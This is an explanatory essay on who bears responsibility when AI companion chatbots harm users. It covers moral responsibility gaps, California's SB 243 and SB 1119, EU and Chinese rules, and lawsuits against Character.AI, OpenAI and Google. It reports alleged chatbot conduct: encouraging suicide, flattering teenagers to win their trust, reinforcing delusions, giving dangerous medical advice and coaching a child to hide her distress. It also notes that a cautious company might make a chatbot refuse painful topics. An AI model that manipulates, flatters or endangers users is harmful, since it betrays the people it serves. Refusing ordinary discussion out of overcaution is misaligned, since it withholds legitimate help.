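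Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves the hardest question open, since people disagree about what counts as a reasonable precaution with AI. Engineers may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect, and others may reasonably disagree. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, where they have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as malpractice.

The comparison with bridges also has a weakness, because a town may need a bridge badly enough to accept the safest one engineers can build, whereas a provider can decide not to sell a companion to frail people at all. "As safe as the technology allows" is therefore a poor defence unless the companion also does its users enough good to justify the remaining risk.

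Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are really four gaps. In the care home, they would look like this:

- **Culpability.** Nobody is to blame for the fall, because nobody could have foreseen or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability.** The resident asks why her companion gave that advice, and nobody who works with it can explain.
- **Public accountability.** If a local council runs the home, citizens may want an explanation from the council, which can't give one because a private contractor keeps the software secret.
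- **Active responsibility.** Each person who could have prevented the fall thinks that safety is someone else's job, or lacks the skill or motivation to do anything about it.

These gaps need different remedies. Insurance could pay for the resident's treatment without explaining anything to her. A tool that showed how the model produced its reply might explain the advice without making anyone more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that one technical or legal fix will solve the whole problem.

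They propose that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person in the chain of design and use should understand what the system can and can't do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold her to account for it, and be able to meet her obligations. A manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road can then be culpable for that decision, even if she couldn't foresee the particular crash. The proposal assigns the duty in advance, while people still have control, which would also have given the resident her best chance of avoiding the fall.

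### Five parties and their duties

A duty should match what a person or organisation can know and change. For the care home, a fair division might look like this:

| Party | What it can know or change | What it owes the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model tends to behave | Testing for dangerous advice, and warning customers about known weaknesses |
| Provider | The companion's role, memory, alerts and marketing | Testing the finished companion for use by frail people, and not selling it for work it can't do |
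| Care institution | Her health, her tablets and the staff's routine | Checking that the companion suits her, and continuing to ask her how she is |
| Family | Her habits, and sometimes the settings | Talking to her and the staff before turning off a safety feature |
| User | How she feels | Ordinary care for herself, as far as she is able |

These duties overlap, and one party's failure doesn't necessarily excuse another's. The son should have asked before he switched off the alerts. But the start-up could have foreseen that tired relatives would do this, and it could have made the companion tell the staff. The care home changed her tablets and should have asked about side effects, whether or not she had a companion.

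The resident has the weakest duty. Her care home gave her the device, so she had good reason to trust it. She would bear more responsibility if she were a retired pharmacist who recognised the danger and ignored it. On these facts, the start-up and the care home seem most at fault, and the developer's share of the blame depends on what it knew and what it told the start-up.

Matthias's worry is still relevant in one kind of case, where everybody did their part and the companion gave bad advice anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the start-up would still owe the resident an explanation and a correction, and a court or insurer could make it pay for her treatment.

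### California's standards and duties

California's SB 243 was the first US state law on companion chatbots to include specific protections for minors. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a general-purpose chatbot may qualify even if its maker sells it for office work. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship, probably including the Alexa that Annabelle quarrelled with.

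The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this includes businesses that deploy another company's chatbot, and advises them to revise their supplier contracts. In the example, the start-up would be an operator and the care home might be one too. The model's developer probably wouldn't be, unless it also offered its own companion.

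The governor signed a second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), on 10 September 2026. It adds much more detailed rules for users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. The table separates the standard in each rule from the operator's duty.

| Subject | The standard | The operator's duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 243) | No reasonable person mistakes the chatbot for a human | Give a clear notice if someone otherwise might | 1 January 2026 |
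| Crisis response (SB 243) | The chatbot doesn't produce suicide or self-harm content | Maintain and publish a protocol that refers users at risk to a crisis service | 1 January 2026 |
| Conduct towards children (SB 1119) | The chatbot doesn't, for example, claim to have emotions, simulate romantic interest or flatter excessively | Take reasonable measures to prevent this | 1 July 2027 |
| Default settings for children (SB 1119) | No long-term conversational memory or push notifications, and at most one hour at a time and two hours a day | Set these limits and let only a parent change them | 1 July 2027 |
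| Risk assessment (SB 1119) | The design doesn't expose children to foreseeable harm | Assess and reduce the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot | 1 July 2027 |

The wording of the conduct rule shows the division most clearly. Each item on its list describes something the chatbot might do, such as "discouraging the child from taking breaks", but it is the operator that must take "reasonable measures to prevent" it. If a companion tells a 14-year-old that it loves her, its reply falls below the standard, but the operator has broken the rule only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent such replies. Likewise, the advice the companion gave the woman with chest pain was bad whether or not the provider had been careless.

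Who can sue also depends on the rule. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 lets a child sue over actual harm caused by a breach of the rules on crisis response, default settings or conduct, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A child can't sue merely because the operator skipped the risk assessment, but public prosecutors can enforce that duty, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

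### What the California rules miss

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and measures against sexually explicit material. According to the National Law Review, SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July. On a plain reading, neither law will require these protections in the first half of 2027. An operator would still be unwise to switch them off, since other laws apply and a court might treat the change as careless.

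If a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the new crisis rule requires the operator to either notify a parent whose account is connected to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator shouldn't notify the parent if this risks serious harm to the child, which protects a teenager who is afraid of her father. Under a separate rule, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of its companion's conversations with her must notify a parent "if practicable". This rule has no express exception for a dangerous parent.

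From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The number will be hard to interpret, because a high count might mean that a companion detects danger well, that it has many users in danger, or that it gives out a crisis number whenever a user sounds sad.

Most of SB 1119 protects only children. An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the same protections, but many will presumably prefer to check. Neither law sets a specific standard for medical advice to adults, so neither would have done much for the woman with chest pain or the resident with the broken hip. Both people would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law.

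The laws also don't cover most of what users lose in an update. An operator has to assess a substantial modification for risks to children, and an update that made a companion much more flattering would probably count as one. But neither law requires notice before a companion's personality changes or the service closes, so they barely address Lange's objection to the provider's power over the relationship.

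### Notices, prohibitions and human help

Mondaq (2026) reviewed the bills that state legislatures were considering early that year and found a shift from requiring notices that tell users what a companion is to limiting what it may do to them. A New York bill would have stopped chatbots from using personal pronouns or simulating emotional relationships with minors. A Tennessee bill would have made it a serious crime to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or simulate a human emotional relationship. The Tennessee bill would have placed the duty on whoever trains the model, whereas California places it on whoever offers the chatbot to users.

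Washington State's HB 2225 combines the approaches. According to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026), the law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and prohibits them from generating sexually explicit or harmful content. The prohibition matters more than the disclosure for a child who already knows her companion is a machine. But harmful content is much harder to define than disclosure, and a cautious company may respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything painful.

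The EU's AI Act also has both kinds of rule. Article 50, which has applied to chatbots since August 2026, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to, even if nobody intended this effect. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

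The threshold of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. A companion that says "one more thing" and keeps a user for another minute and a half manipulates her, but probably doesn't do enough harm to break Article 5. The case for a violation would be much stronger if it did this every night to a man with dementia until he stopped sleeping.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft went further than SB 243 in several ways. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The provider would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave, and it could not simulate an older user's relatives. The final rules may differ from the draft on these details.

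A human takeover could help a user whose companion keeps giving the wrong answer. It also means that a stranger reads a conversation the user thought was private, and that the provider needs enough trained staff overnight. Like the Californian laws and the EU's Act, the draft gives the duty to a person or organisation rather than to the companion.

### Five ways to sue

Most of the lawsuits over chatbots rely on older law, and the claimants have to prove different things depending on the legal theory:

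- **Negligence** means that the company didn't take reasonable care and somebody suffered harm as a result. This is the closest to moral blame.
- **Product liability** concerns a defective design or a missing warning. Where it is strict, the company can be liable even if it was careful.
- **Consumer protection** concerns misleading customers, for instance by calling a chatbot safe when it isn't.
- **Public nuisance** means that the company's conduct endangers the health or safety of the public in general.
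- **Breach of a statute**, such as SB 243, requires the claimant to identify the particular rule that the company broke.

Strict liability avoids much of Matthias's problem, because a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone could control or predict the chatbot's reply. But she still has to show that a defect caused the harm, which can be very hard after a suicide, because suicides usually have several causes. The company may say that the person was already ill, and the family may argue that this is why the chatbot was dangerous.

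Consumer-protection suits focus on what the company said rather than what its chatbot said. A state can argue that the company promised safety it couldn't deliver, without establishing what caused any one death. But a company could protect itself from such suits by promising less, without changing the product. Pennsylvania's suit over the chatbot psychiatrist relied instead on a law about practising medicine.

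### Character.AI: a ruling and a settlement

In one of the first prominent cases, a 14-year-old boy killed himself in 2024 after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His family alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. The company argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the family's claims. She declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let the product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge allowed the family to argue that Google, also a defendant, had supplied a component of the product. If that argument succeeds, claimants could hold a model's developer liable as well as the companion's provider.

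The ruling only allowed the family to continue its case. Tulfo and Liu report that Character.AI then agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or contributed to the boy's death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and unpleasant. The company told Tulfo and Liu that in 2025 it had removed open-ended chat for users under 18.

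### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's argument about misuse puts some of the responsibility on the user. This is reasonable when an adult deliberately defeats a safety feature to see what will happen. The argument is much less convincing for a teenager in a crisis, since the company could foresee that such users would try. The argument about referrals is stronger but not decisive, because a chatbot can give someone a crisis number many times and still say something in between that makes him less likely to call.

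In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General's Office alleges in the complaint that minors have become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion". According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the suit includes claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. It names both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

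On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust. The states say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. Their claims rely on consumer-protection law and public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

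The states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and orders to change how ChatGPT works. They also want limits on developing AI that can improve itself, which has little to do with chatbots flattering teenagers. No court had established any of the states' allegations when they filed.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". That is true, and Simpson and Müller make a similar point about bridges. But the states can accept it and still argue that OpenAI should have been more open about the imperfections. To decide whether the company misled anyone, the courts will have to examine what it knew and what it told the public.

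### The Gemini complaint

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports the complaint, which calls her Emma. Emma used Gemini on a laptop from her school, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her parents allege that it diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She didn't attempt suicide. At one point she asked the chatbot how to stop her "addiction" to talking with it.

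Her parents accuse Google of negligence, fraudulent concealment and causing emotional distress. They also say that Gemini's design was defective, that Google didn't warn users of the dangers, and that the company violated SB 243. To prove the last claim, they will have to show that Gemini counts as a companion chatbot. SB 243 most directly covers the allegation about planning a suicide. SB 1119 addresses two of the other allegations by requiring measures to prevent a chatbot from diagnosing a child or discouraging her from telling an adult about her health. Those rules don't start until July 2027.

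The complaint also says that nobody alerted her parents or her school. SB 243 doesn't require an operator to do that. Even under SB 1119, Google could meet the rule on imminent danger by connecting her directly to a crisis line. The parents may therefore do better to argue that a careful company would have alerted someone, whatever minimum the bills set.

Google's spokesperson said the company has shown hotline information in search for years and has built the same protections into its AI search features. That statement doesn't establish what Gemini showed Emma. The complaint gives only her parents' account, which no court has tested.

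In a related case described in the same Common Dreams article, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a child through the addictive design of their social media platforms. The verdict suggests that a jury can hold a company responsible for how it designs its products, though a feed of other people's posts differs from a chatbot that writes its own replies.

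### What the law can't settle

Legal practice fits Bryson's view very well. In every statute and lawsuit here, lawmakers and plaintiffs treat the companion as something people make and sell, and try to hold responsible the people or companies who should have done better. The practice also fits Johnson's view, since judging a defective design claim means evaluating the machine's own dispositions before identifying who gave it those dispositions. Véliz could accept it too, because nobody has tried to punish a chatbot.

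But the same practice also fits views that those philosophers reject. Floridi and Sanders could say that a regulator who orders a company to withdraw a harmful companion has correctly identified the source of the harm. Misselhorn could say that SB 1119 describes how a functional moral agent should treat a child, and makes the operator responsible because the agent can't be. All these philosophers agree that people are responsible for what they build, so a judgment against a provider doesn't favour any of their theories.

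Lawmakers also have practical reasons to make the company the duty-bearer. A company has money to pay compensation, can change its product and can send somebody to court to explain it. A companion has no money of its own, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing to the resident with the broken hip, even if the companion turned out to have a rich inner life.

A legislature could change these facts by requiring every companion to carry insurance and allowing people to sue it directly, much as they can sue a company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention that the European Parliament discussed a kind of "electronic personhood" in 2017. Such a law would give the companion legal duties without making it any more capable of understanding them. Companies already have legal duties, and people don't take this as proof that companies have feelings.

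Laws are also compromises. In a California State Senate press release, Buffy Wicks, a supporter of SB 1119, says that she and her colleagues "negotiated for months with stakeholders". The law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032. This may be a sensible way to protect small firms from high costs, but a small firm's companion can harm a child as badly as a large firm's. Dai suggests that we see AI as the outcome of political processes, which describes these rules well but doesn't show that the outcome is right.

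SB 1119 requires operators to take measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious. A child may feel obliged to stay with a companion that says it has feelings. Preventing that is a good enough reason for the rule, so lawmakers didn't need to know whether any chatbot is conscious.
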